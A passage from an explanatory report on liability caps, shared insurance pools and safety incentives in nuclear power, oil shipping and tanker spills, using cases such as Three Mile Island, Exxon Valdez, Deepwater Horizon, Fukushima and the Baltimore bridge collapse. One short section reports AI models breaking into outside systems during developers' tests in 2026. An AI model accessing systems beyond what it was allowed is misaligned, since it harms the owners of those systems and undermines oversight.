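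GPU's customers could not punish it by leaving, because households in its territory had no other supplier. Many instead helped pay for the accident, because state regulators let GPU's companies recover part of the cost of replacement power through higher bills. The regulators also took both reactors at the site out of the *rate base*, the investments on which a utility may earn a return, while the NRC kept the undamaged reactor shut. GAO blames the removal from the rate base for much of the companies' lost earning power. Moody's, the credit rating agency, downgraded their securities, and two of the three operating companies no longer earned enough to issue long-term bonds legally. A group of 45 banks still agreed to lend up to $292 million. Lenders and shareholders put pressure on GPU largely in response to what regulators would let it charge.

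By 1983 the estimated cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island had reached $975 million. This was about a fifth of the assets of the plant's owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), and 70 percent of the $1.4 billion GPU had invested in its operating companies' stock. Insurance covered some of the cost, including $96 million of the first $120 million spent. Although most of the damage was to GPU's own plant, it brought the country's fourteenth-largest investor-owned electric utility close to insolvency. If the reactor had also contaminated a city, GPU would have had little left to compensate victims. Tokyo Electric, for example, later needed state support after the Fukushima accident.

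### Exxon and BP

The worst tanker spill and the worst offshore well spill in American history both involved companies rich enough to pay. Exxon's *Brief for Petitioners*, its argument to the Supreme Court, lists the main payments for the *Exxon Valdez*, and ExxonMobil's *The Valdez oil spill* gives the total. For BP's Deepwater Horizon accident, Insurance Journal's *BP’s Potential Pricetag for Gulf Oil Spill* (2012) lists the early payments, Fortune's *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims* (2015) reports the government settlement, and BP (2016) gives the total.

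| Payment | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup and emergency response | $2.1 billion | $14 billion by early 2012 |
| Private claims | $300 million in voluntary settlements | $6.1 billion by early 2012, plus a settlement then estimated at $7.8 billion |
| Governments, including fines | $1.0 billion | About $18 billion, agreed in 2015 |
| Company's own total | More than $4.3 billion | $61.6 billion before tax |

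(The rows omit some payments, so they do not add up to the totals.)

Exxon's cleanup bill for the Exxon Valdez spill was almost double its yearly profit from petroleum operations in the United States. White's *Investor Response to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* found a strongly negative investor reaction to Exxon that did not spread to the rest of the oil industry. But analysts doubted that the company was in serious danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Estimates Alaska Oil Spill Cleanup Will Cost $1.3 Billion*, published before the estimate rose.

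The longest fight over the Exxon Valdez spill was about *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant on top of compensating its victims. A jury awarded $5 billion in 1994, and an appeals court later halved that. In 2008 the Supreme Court cut the award to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation for the victims' losses, as Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Rules $2.5 Billion Exxon-Valdez Damages Excessive* (2008) reports. The average for each of about 32,000 claimants fell from $156,000 under the jury's award to $16,000, before interest. ExxonMobil's annual profit was about $40.6 billion by then, so the final award equaled less than five days' profit.

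The cut weakened deterrence only if Exxon's ordinary payments fell short of the harm. The owner of a grounded supertanker is almost certain to be sued, so extra damages were not needed to make up for owners who escape lawsuits.

The share of the harm that Exxon paid for depends on the value of an unspoiled coast. A study for the state of Alaska estimated the loss of *passive use value*, what people would pay to protect a place even if they never visit it, at $2.8 billion, according to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Economic Impacts of the Spill*. Adding the cleanup and about $500 million of private losses brings the harm to $5.4 billion, of which Exxon's $4.3 billion is about 80 percent. But the study asked people what they would pay, a method that economists dispute. If one instead uses the $900 million that governments accepted for damage to natural resources, the harm was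 $3.5 billion, less than Exxon paid. By either estimate, Exxon paid for a far larger share of the harm than the theory predicts for a firm that cannot pay.

Exxon told the court that it had also tightened its rules after the spill. Ships slowed down in ice, captains had to stay on the bridge, and officers faced random alcohol tests. Fear of another bill may explain these changes, but new legal requirements and embarrassment may too.

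The Oil Pollution Act limited **BP**'s liability for damages to $75 million, excluding cleanup costs. In an October 2010 statement to the court, BP (2010) waived the limit but denied gross negligence, a finding of which would have removed the limit anyway. By early 2012, BP's compensation fund had paid out about 80 times the limit.

BP's shares fell from $59.48 on the day before the explosion to $27 on June 25, a drop of 55 percent, according to Market Realist's *BP lost 55% shareholder value after the Deepwater Horizon incident* (2014). An event study described in VoxEU's *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* found an abnormal fall of only about 6 percent over one week. The figures differ partly because the well leaked for nearly three months and the likely bill kept growing. The largest fall came after April 28, once officials had declared the spill nationally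 significant and President Obama had said that BP would ultimately be responsible for the cost of the response. Investors therefore reacted most after they learned who would pay, which suggests that much of the pressure they put on BP stemmed from its legal liability.

BP's bill kept rising for years. Fortune put the total at $53.8 billion in 2015, and a year later BP put it at $61.6 billion. The after-tax cost was $44.0 billion, because lower tax payments shifted more than a quarter of the total to governments. BP sold assets to help pay. Its partner Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well, gave up its stake and paid BP $4 billion to settle the claims between them. The $2 billion firm in the earlier example would have run out of money during the cleanup.

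Nearly all the costs that BP listed were for cleanup, compensation or penalties, including $175 million to settle a lawsuit by investors who had bought shares after the explosion. Such a total would not include lost sales, so it cannot prove that customers did nothing. Some evidence suggests that any commercial damage was limited. PLOS's *Largest marine oil spill in history didn't harm BP's long-term stock market* (2022) describes research by McGuire and colleagues, who found that BP's reputation declined through 2017 but that its medium- and long-term returns were not significantly affected. This need not conflict with the 55 percent fall, because the shares later recovered some of their value, and someone who buys after a fall can earn a normal return even if the company remains worth less than before.

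### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

There is very little evidence about how markets have reacted to AI incidents, and apparently no event study or measured loss of customers comparable to those above. Part of the reason is that the effect on share prices is hard to measure. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Google and Meta, which confirmed similar intrusions, do have traded shares, but they earn most of their money from advertising. If an incident cost a $2 trillion company $1 billion, its shares would fall by 0.05 percent, far too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement.

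Customers could also respond by cancelling contracts or by demanding audits and a right to compensation. Most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders would learn only of the changes a company chose to announce. It is therefore too early to conclude that markets ignored these incidents. BP's experience suggests that investors will react more strongly once it is clear that a developer must pay for the harm. It may be some time before a court or government decides whether AI developers must do so.

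## Capped liability and shared insurance in nuclear power

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the total that victims can claim from the nuclear industry after one accident and requires operators to arrange the money beforehand. The cap is now about $16.3 billion. Nearly all of it would come from the owners of the country's large reactors, in equal shares per reactor, whichever plant had the accident. The responsible firm would pay only a small part of the compensation, but every other operator has a reason to care how that firm runs its plant.

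### From a government guarantee to shared premiums

The 1957 Act required each operator to buy as much liability insurance as private companies would sell, which was $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability for one accident at the sum of the two, $560 million. That was 8 percent of the $7 billion of property damage in the worst-case estimate of the time. Congress meant the scheme to last ten years, expecting that a good safety record would persuade insurers to offer more. They did not offer enough, and Congress renewed the Act in 1966.

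In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. The cap stayed at $560 million, but each reactor owner now had to contribute between $2 million and $5 million after a serious accident anywhere in the country. This is a *retrospective premium*, an insurance payment that members of an industry owe only after one of them has had an accident. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Supreme Court in 1978, explained that $315 million of the $560 million would have come from the owners of 63 plants, $140 million from private insurers and the remaining $105 million from the government.

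Each new reactor added $5 million to the pool and reduced the government's share. The share reached zero in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor was licensed, according to the report to Congress that NRC chairman Hanson (2021) approved in *SECY-21-0072*. From then on the cap grew with the pool. Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and tied it to inflation. In 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065. That date affects only new reactors, because plants that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate.

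Each reactor contributes a fixed sum to the pool, so the amount available to victims falls when reactors close. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020.

### Two accidents under today's rules

The current layers appear in the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a paper from July 2025:

| Who pays | Maximum for one accident | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers of the damaged site | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
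| Owners of 95 reactors, $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| The same owners, a 5 percent surcharge of $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Congress | Whatever it decides to vote | No set limit |

(The 95 are the 94 operating reactors and a retired unit at San Onofre in California that still belongs to the pool.)

One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the first layer and administers the second. A site with a single reactor pays it about $1.1 million a year on average for $500 million of cover. At that rate, a site's premiums would take about 450 years to add up to one full payout. The insurers must expect full payouts to be rarer than that, because the premiums also have to cover small claims and expenses.

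Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. The other $9.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, comes to $100 million each. A company with one reactor owes $100 million and a company with ten owes $1 billion. The amount a company owes doesn't depend on how safely it ran its plants, or on whether the accident happened at one of them.

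The money would arrive slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, puts the most an owner must pay in a year at $24.7 million per reactor. The pool can collect about $2.3 billion a year, so it would need just over four years to raise $9.5 billion. The annual limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but it makes victims wait longer for compensation unless someone lends the pool money in the meantime. A federal court must also approve a plan before more than 15 percent of the funds are paid out, so that early claimants do not use up money needed for illnesses that appear years later.

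An accident that did $100 billion of damage would exhaust every layer of coverage. Each reactor's owner would pay the full $165.9 million, and insurers and owners would supply $16.3 billion in total, leaving about $84 billion of damage uncovered. If a court divided the money in proportion to losses, victims would get 16 cents for each dollar they lost. In 1988 Congress adopted the goal of "full and prompt compensation" for all claims after such a disaster, but the Act names no source for the money. Taxpayers might pay, or Congress might charge the reactor owners again.

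An accident involving several reactors raises the cap. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the pool would pay once for each damaged reactor. Owners of reactors elsewhere would owe almost $500 million per reactor.

Small reactors have lighter insurance requirements. Several units of 100 to 300 megawatts each at one plant count as a single reactor, up to a total of 1,300 megawatts. Six 120-megawatt units would together owe at most $165.9 million, compared with nearly $1 billion for six large reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the insurance pool and still have something close to the 1957 arrangement, with private insurance of at most $74 million and then government money up to a total of $560 million. That total has not changed since 1957, so inflation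 has removed roughly nine-tenths of its value. One NuScale Power design puts up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water, and such a plant would carry $74 million of private insurance. The NRC has been studying whether to require more.

### What operators gave in return

Operators accepted several duties along with the cap. They had to buy the maximum insurance on the market, which a firm with few assets would rarely choose to do. They also had to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which in effect makes them strictly liable. A victim does not have to show that the operator was careless, and the operator cannot argue that the accident was someone else's fault. Victims still have to show that the accident caused their harm, which is difficult for a resident who develops cancer fifteen years later.

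Operators may have given up less through the waiver than it seems. Residents who challenged the Act in the 1970s called the waiver an idle gesture because courts, they argued, would probably have held nuclear operators strictly liable anyway. The Supreme Court did not accept this argument. Even if the residents were right, a guaranteed waiver is worth more to a victim than a probable court ruling, especially if the ruling would take years and differ from state to state.

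The Act also makes operators cover accidents caused by their suppliers. Under *exclusive liability*, the operator alone is liable for an accident, and its suppliers are not. The American version has much the same effect, because victims may sue a supplier but the operator's cover pays. This is why General Electric wanted the Act as much as the utilities did. Under exclusive liability, victims do not have to work out whether a valve, a pump or the operator was at fault, and dozens of suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. The drawback is that the company that designed the reactor does not pay the public for a bad design. Utilities can refuse to buy such a design, but they cannot find every flaw before an accident.

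Firms already had to be licensed, so accepting a license as a condition of the liability cap was hardly a concession, but the condition limited the cap to firms that regulators had approved. Congress went further for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government pays their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion, and relies on fines and criminal penalties to keep them careful.

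More than sixty years after the Act passed, it is still unclear whether its ban on punitive damages covers every accident or only those in which government money might be needed. The report that Hanson approved recommends that Congress clarify this.

### *Duke Power* and Three Mile Island

People living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued in 1973 to have the Act struck down, and at first they won. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) reports that on March 31, 1977, federal judge James McMillan held that the cap violated the Constitution's guarantees of due process and equal protection. McMillan gave three main reasons under due process: the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, it encouraged irresponsibility about safety, and victims got nothing in exchange for giving up their right to sue for more.

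The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless the legislature acted in an arbitrary and irrational way. The Court found the cap rational because Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and they would not do so without one. Chief Justice Burger conceded that any particular figure would be arbitrary to some degree, since nobody could calculate the right one. But he considered the chance of an accident causing more than $560 million in damage remote, and noted that Congress had promised to take whatever action was needed if one happened. The Court also rejected the complaint that victims got nothing in exchange, because it considered an assured fund a fair substitute for suing a utility that might run out of money early on.

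McMillan's point about irresponsibility was the one that concerned safety. The Court answered that the cap did not change the licensing process, and that the utility would itself suffer "perhaps the largest damages" in an accident, possibly to the point of bankruptcy. The first answer assumes that regulators are good enough to make up for weaker liability. The second, about the size of the operator's own losses, was tested within nine months.

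In the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, the utility bore the largest losses. Insurers paid about $71 million for claims by the public, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. The utility's cleanup cost nearly $1 billion, 23 times what the claimants received. The insurers' payments came entirely from the first layer of insurance, which was then $140 million or $160 million (NRC documents differ).

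The insurers quickly paid claims for simple losses. They had staff ready to help by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Disputed claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

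From 1957 to the end of 2018, American Nuclear Insurers handled claims from 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses. None has used up the first layer, so no American operator has had to pay a retrospective premium for another's accident. The scheme has a good record with small claims but has never faced a catastrophe. The Court's second answer also fits small accidents best, because if a release did $100 billion of damage to the public, the loss of a reactor worth several billion dollars would be a minor part of the total.

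### How large the subsidy is

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure against damage above it. The subsidy's yearly value for one reactor is the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average damage above the cap. If such an accident has a chance of one in 100,000 a year and causes an average of $60 billion in damage above the cap, the subsidy is worth $600,000 a year.

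The Congressional Budget Office arrived at about that figure in 2008, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new reactor. The economists Heyes and Liston-Heyes had put the subsidy at $2.3 million per reactor per year in 1998, or $237 million for the whole industry, correcting a much higher estimate by Dubin and Rothwell. Even $2.3 million is small next to a reactor's annual revenue, but it is twice what a single-reactor site pays each year for liability insurance.

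The estimates depend on a probability that nobody can observe. The report that Hanson approved gives a 5 percent chance of damage to a reactor core over ten years, presumably for all American reactors together. With 94 reactors, that is one damaged core in about 19,000 years of reactor operation. If every such accident did $100 billion of damage, the unfunded $84 billion would make the subsidy worth about $4.5 million per reactor per year. Ignoring inflation and changes in the cap, the Heyes and Liston-Heyes figure would be right if about half of the accidents did that much damage, and the Budget Office's if about one in seven did. The only large American power reactor to melt down since the Act's first premiums did very little damage outside the plant, while three reactors at Fukushima did a great deal. There are too few cases to rule out either estimate.

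Defenders of the Act reply that bankruptcy would cap liability anyway. A company with two reactors and $10 billion of assets might cause $100 billion of damage. Without the Act or insurance, victims could collect at most $10 billion, compared with $16.3 billion under the Act. The Act leaves the victims of such a company better off, and much of the "subsidy" is a consequence of limited liability, which companies in every industry have.

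The reply is correct about compensation but does not address deterrence. The company in the example would lose all $10 billion without the Act, but under the Act it owes $332 million in premiums and loses its damaged reactor. Victims receive more while the company that harmed them pays less, because other operators make up the difference.

How much a liability cap weakens a firm's incentive to be careful depends on what else the firm owns. A company whose only valuable asset is one reactor will lose nearly everything in a meltdown with or without a cap, so the cap barely changes its behaviour. A rich company would also lose other assets without a cap. The moral hazard is therefore worst among rich firms, which would have the strongest incentive to be careful under ordinary liability. In the earlier worked example, with $50 billion of harm, a firm with $50 billion of assets and no cap would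 spend the ideal $30.6 million a year on care. If a cap cut its loss to a $5 billion reactor plus a premium of $166 million, it would spend about $9.2 million.

The reply also depends on the assumption that the alternative is ordinary liability. If the alternative is compulsory insurance for the full damage, the whole amount above the cap is a subsidy. But private insurers have never offered nearly that much coverage. The $500 million they sell today is less, after inflation, than the $60 million they sold in 1957, which would be worth nearly $700 million now. The shared pool has reduced the need for more, so this comparison doesn't measure only insurers' confidence. A requirement to insure for $100 billion would probably amount to a ban on private reactors, which some critics of nuclear power would welcome and most free-market critics of the Act would not.

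### Why operators inspect each other

A firm that must pay for other firms' accidents has a reason to make them careful. Suppose all the operators in the worked example could decide together how much each plant should spend on safety. They would count the $5 billion reactor and nearly $16 billion in premiums as their own loss, and would want each plant to spend about $19 million a year, twice what the single operator would choose under the cap. To make sure each plant spent that much, they would need to be able to inspect each other's plants and put pressure on a careless member.

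American operators built such a system after Three Mile Island. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that sets performance standards, sends teams to evaluate every plant, accredits training and circulates reports on equipment failures and errors. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the country has belonged to it since the start. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it then had 27 members and a budget of $81.6 million, or about $0.8 million per reactor. A third of its technical staff were on loan from the industry, and in 2006 utilities also lent more than 600 employees for short assignments, many of them to help evaluate other companies' plants.

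Each evaluation ends with a briefing for the utility's chief executive, and the plant receives a numerical grade. If the utility ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance, but it has never needed to.

That last threat is serious because of a rule the NRC adopted after Three Mile Island, which requires every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. Only one company sells this insurance to American plants, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL is a *mutual insurer*, owned by the firms it insures, which pay for each other's losses. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes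 the credit rating agency AM Best, which describes NEIL as underwriting essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. NEIL's members have told INPO to let NEIL read their evaluation reports, and NEIL checks these for problems that could affect whether a plant is insurable. A company that defied INPO could thus lose the insurance it needs to comply with NRC rules. Access to the reports also overcomes, at least for property damage, much of an insurer's usual difficulty in observing how careful its clients are.

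The retrospective premiums alone do not explain all this. They had been law for more than three years before the accident, and operators had not set up anything like INPO. The sum at stake was also small, at most $5 million per reactor. The accident showed operators that they shared a much larger risk. Share values fell 6.6 percent among the more heavily nuclear companies. For a utility worth $1 billion, that meant a loss of $66 million, about thirteen times the largest premium it could have owed on one reactor. INPO attributes the industry's support to the recognition that one utility's actions affect all of them. The premium rose to today's $158 million only later, giving operators a financial stake to match the risk they share.

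*Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's book about the industry's recovery, takes its title from that shared risk. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and describes safety practices before the accident as appalling. The book treats INPO as a powerful cause of the change that followed, and presents self-regulation as a surprising success. Rees also grouped the presidential inquiry's recommendations under four themes, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists as management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience, and professionalism. INPO's programmes follow these themes closely. Its evaluations reach the top of each company, and its event reports let plants learn from each other's mistakes.

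Several features of the industry made this easier than it would be elsewhere. There were few companies, and most sold electricity in separate territories, so they gave up little by sharing what they knew. INPO's board was almost entirely chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility had to face peers who might have to pay for its failure. The NRC backed INPO up with its power to shut a plant down. The NRC also relies on INPO's accreditation of training, subject to a yearly check, and INPO wrote part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC published in 2026.

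Secrecy was another condition. INPO and its members keep plant evaluations confidential, and members avoid using them in lawsuits, so staff can admit faults without giving plaintiffs evidence. NRC officials may read the reports at the plant if the company agrees, but residents and outside researchers cannot, so the public has to take the quality of the inspections largely on trust.

The industry's performance improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from its work rather than from the stricter NRC rules of the same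 years or owners' commercial interest in keeping reactors running. Two decades of evaluations also did not prevent severe damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, discovered in 2002. INPO traced the damage partly to a weak safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry.

New companies may strain this system. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that an accident at any plant, including a newcomer's, would hurt the whole industry. But some reactor developers want to protect their designs from competitors and won't talk to INPO without nondisclosure agreements, which it is now negotiating. INPO has had little contact with other developers, many of which make very small reactors. The Act also leaves these small-reactor makers outside the shared pool, so established operators would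 not owe a premium for their accidents but would still suffer from the public reaction.

### Japan and India

Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault and does not cap what they owe. Tokyo Electric was therefore liable for the full cost of the Fukushima accident of 2011. The Congressional Research Service, relying on media reports, puts damages to the public above $90 billion. The report that Hanson approved gives more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars, apparently including cleanup. No utility could pay either sum. The Japanese government provided the money to continue compensation and took control of the company in 2012. It also set up a fund to which other nuclear utilities contribute, so Japan adopted a form of shared payment only after the accident.

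Tokyo Electric faced unlimited liability, unlike its American counterparts, and evidently was still not safe enough. This is only weak evidence that caps are not the main cause of carelessness, because the failings of Japan's regulator make the case a poor test of liability alone. The judgment-proof model predicts this outcome for a firm whose debts to victims far exceed its assets. An American accident on that scale would also have left the government to deal with the remaining damage. With a limit of $47.8 billion for three reactors, $90 billion of damage would leave $42 billion for Congress to deal with, and $200 billion would leave $152 billion.

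International cover would add little. The United States belongs to a convention under which member countries contribute to compensation after a large accident in any of them. For an American accident, it would currently provide up to about $57 million.

India moved away from exclusive liability and then back towards it. Union Carbide had settled for only $470 million after the 1984 gas leak at its Bhopal plant, and Indian lawmakers were wary of letting foreign suppliers escape responsibility. Their 2010 nuclear liability law allowed an operator that had compensated victims to recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. That kept some pressure on reactor designers, but foreign companies were reluctant to sell on those terms. The SHANTI Act of 2025 replaced the law and largely left such recovery to the contract between operator and supplier.

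Investors can also worry about liability where the law already directs claims to the operator. In 2026 Japan agreed to help finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. According to a Financial Times report reposted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), the talks stalled because Japanese lenders feared having to pay for a meltdown in the United States. The U.S. commerce department assured them verbally that they would not, but the lenders wanted the promise in legal terms, which people familiar with the talks said could take months or years.

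## Liability limits and compensation funds in oil shipping and aviation

American shipowners got a liability cap in 1851, more than a century before nuclear operators did. Under the law, a shipowner owes victims at most the value of the ship after the accident plus the freight charges due for the voyage. The limit applies only if the owner did not know about the problem that caused the accident.

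This formula caps the owner's total loss at the ship's value before the accident, however much damage the ship does to others. Suppose a ship worth $100 million hits a pier and is worth $40 million afterwards. The owner has lost $60 million and owes up to $40 million, for a total of at most $100 million. If the ship sinks, the owner has lost $100 million and owes nothing. The law in effect treats each ship as a company with no other assets, even if its owner has fifty more ships. Owners can also insure the ship itself, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that they don't have to give that insurance money to victims.

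The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off southwest England in March 1967 and released more than 100,000 tons of crude oil. The cleanup cost about $8 million, but American law limited the owners' liability to the value of what remained of the ship, which was a lifeboat worth $50. Britain and France eventually got a settlement of £3 million, but only after Britain had a sister ship arrested in Singapore. That would have been impossible if the owners had only one ship.

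### The Baltimore bridge

Shipowners still use the 1851 law. On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers and blocking the port. Within a week, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. ABA Journal reports that a new bridge could cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, so the limit would have covered about 1 percent of the replacement cost.

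The companies ended up paying far more. They first agreed to pay $102 million for the federal government's response costs, nearly all that the Justice Department had claimed, partly under the Oil Pollution Act. In January 2026 Judge James Bredar let Synergy invoke the 1851 law too, although Maryland had objected that a manager is not an owner (Insurance Journal, 2026). Even so, in May the two companies settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, 51 times the limit. The state had examined the companies' resources and insurance and concluded that it could not recover more (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026).

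The companies probably settled because they feared losing their liability limit at trial. On the day the state announced the final settlement, federal prosecutors charged Synergy with failing to report a hazard it knew about, and that kind of knowledge can remove the limit. If losing at trial would have cost $4.3 billion, settling for $2.25 billion made sense if the companies thought they were slightly more likely than not to lose. This estimate is rough because Maryland might have won less than the full cost of the bridge, and the companies might not have been able to pay the full amount.

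The workers' families settled days before the trial was due to begin, and Bredar postponed it indefinitely (Kunzelman, 2026, *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse*). On August 25 the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss, relying on a 1927 Supreme Court decision, *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, rather than on the cap. Under that decision, people cannot recover lost income after an accident that damaged only someone else's property. Longshoremen and sugar companies had lost money when the bridge fell, but they did not own it. Baltimore may still pursue a claim over a water main under the river, and four claims for damaged cargo survive (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*).

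The settlement allows for the companies to recover some of what they paid, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that they are also appealing the dismissal of their lawsuit against the shipbuilder, Hyundai.

### Treaties and funds for tanker spills

After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, the industry set up voluntary schemes while governments negotiated treaties. In 1969 tanker owners agreed to repay governments for cleanup costs of up to $100 per ton of ship, with a maximum of $10 million. Two years later oil companies added a second layer of compensation. The treaties of 1969 and 1971 kept this division of costs between shipowners and oil buyers, and made it compulsory in the countries that joined.

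Revised versions from 1992 now apply in most of the world, though not in the United States. *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) contains the texts. It is published by the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), the intergovernmental body in London that runs the second layer. The shipowner is strictly liable, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war and sabotage by outsiders. Victims generally cannot sue the crew, the manager or the company that chartered the ship. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance up to the owner's liability limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

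The limit depends on the ship's gross tonnage, *T*, which measures its enclosed volume. For ships above 5,000 tons it is

4,510,000 + 631 × (*T* − 5,000),

up to a maximum of 89,770,000, which a ship reaches at about 140,000 tons. Smaller ships have a flat limit of 4,510,000. The unit is the Special Drawing Right (SDR), which the International Monetary Fund bases on a basket of currencies. A brochure from IOPC Funds (2017) converts it at about $1.37, the rate behind the dollar figures here.

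| Who pays | Running total for one spill |
|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurer | $6 million to $123 million, depending on the ship's size |
| Oil receivers, through the 1992 Fund | $277 million |
| Oil receivers in the 34 countries that joined the Supplementary Fund | $1.02 billion |

Unlike the 1851 limit, this one does not fall when the ship sinks. It is also harder to break, because victims must prove that the owner personally meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly while knowing that damage would probably result. Owners accepted strict liability and compulsory insurance in return for a limit they could rely on, much as American nuclear operators did.

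The tanker *Terranova*, which capsized and sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, shows how the layers work. At 498 gross tons, the ship had an owner's liability limit of $6.2 million by law. The owner had also joined a voluntary agreement for small tankers, under which it and its insurer reimburse the fund until they have paid $27.3 million in all. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 41,516 claims from three coastal provinces by the end of 2025. An owner's reasonable spending to limit pollution also counts towards the total, so the insurer claimed $12.6 million for responding to the spill and $7.9 million for work on the wreck.

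IOPC Funds expects claims to exceed the voluntary limit. If valid claims came to $50 million, the insurer would pay $6.2 million under the treaty and another $21.1 million under the voluntary agreement, and oil receivers would pay the remaining $22.7 million. If valid claims came to $400 million, payments would stop at $277 million because the Philippines has not joined the Supplementary Fund, and claimants would receive about 69% of what they were owed.

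The treaty also defines damage narrowly. It covers cleanup, property damage and lost income, but for harm to nature it covers only the cost of reasonable restoration work. Alaska's study after the *Exxon Valdez* spill valued an unspoiled coast at $2.8 billion, and the treaty would not have covered that amount.

### Who pays, and what it does for safety

Companies pay into the 1992 Fund if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Receivers in India accounted for 17 percent of this oil in 2024, and those in Japan and South Korea for about 10 percent each. In November 2025 the member countries approved levies of £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence for each of the 1.43 billion tonnes received in 2024. A full payout of $277 million would cost only about 19 cents a tonne.

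Such a small levy hardly affects anyone's behaviour. A refinery also pays the same amount per tonne whether it hires the best tankers or the worst, and the treaty protects it from lawsuits as a charterer unless it was reckless or meant to cause the damage. The fund therefore spreads losses well but gives oil buyers little reason to prevent them. Nuclear operators have far more at stake in each other's accidents.

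Shipowners have a stronger incentive, partly because of how they are insured. Most large ships get liability cover from protection and indemnity clubs, mutual insurers whose members are shipowners. The twelve clubs of the International Group insure roughly 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share each other's largest claims. A club can inspect a ship and refuse to cover it.

In practice, shipowners had borne 86 percent of the cost, a 2016 review found, according to a record of decisions by IOPC Funds (2025). The voluntary agreements call for a correction when either side bears more than 60 percent, but the parties took no action because claims from the large *Hebei Spirit* spill were still open. The next review covers the decade to February 2026.

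Governments have usually raised the limits after large spills. In IOPC Funds' *Revision of Maximum Amount of Compensation Available Under the 1992 Conventions* (2000), the British delegation pointed out that compensation had worked in some recent cases only because governments, insurers and, after the *Erika* spill off France, private companies advanced money to claimants in difficulty. Later that year governments agreed to raise the limits by about half, and in 2003 they created the Supplementary Fund, which has never had to pay compensation.

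The system has never had to cover a spill as expensive as the *Exxon Valdez*. IOPC Funds has paid about $1 billion in compensation since 1978, across nearly 160 incidents. Exxon spent about $2 billion on the *Exxon Valdez* cleanup alone, twice the maximum that all three layers together can provide today for a single spill.

### The American law of 1990

The United States stayed outside the treaties and passed its own law, the Oil Pollution Act, after the *Exxon Valdez*. Like the treaties, the act makes the owner strictly liable up to a limit based on tonnage, requires proof that the owner can pay, and provides a fund for claims the owner doesn't cover. It overrides the 1851 limit for oil spills. It also lets people claim lost profits when the oil damaged someone else's property, so a fishing guide can recover lost income after a spill, though a Baltimore longshoreman could not do so after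 the bridge collapse.

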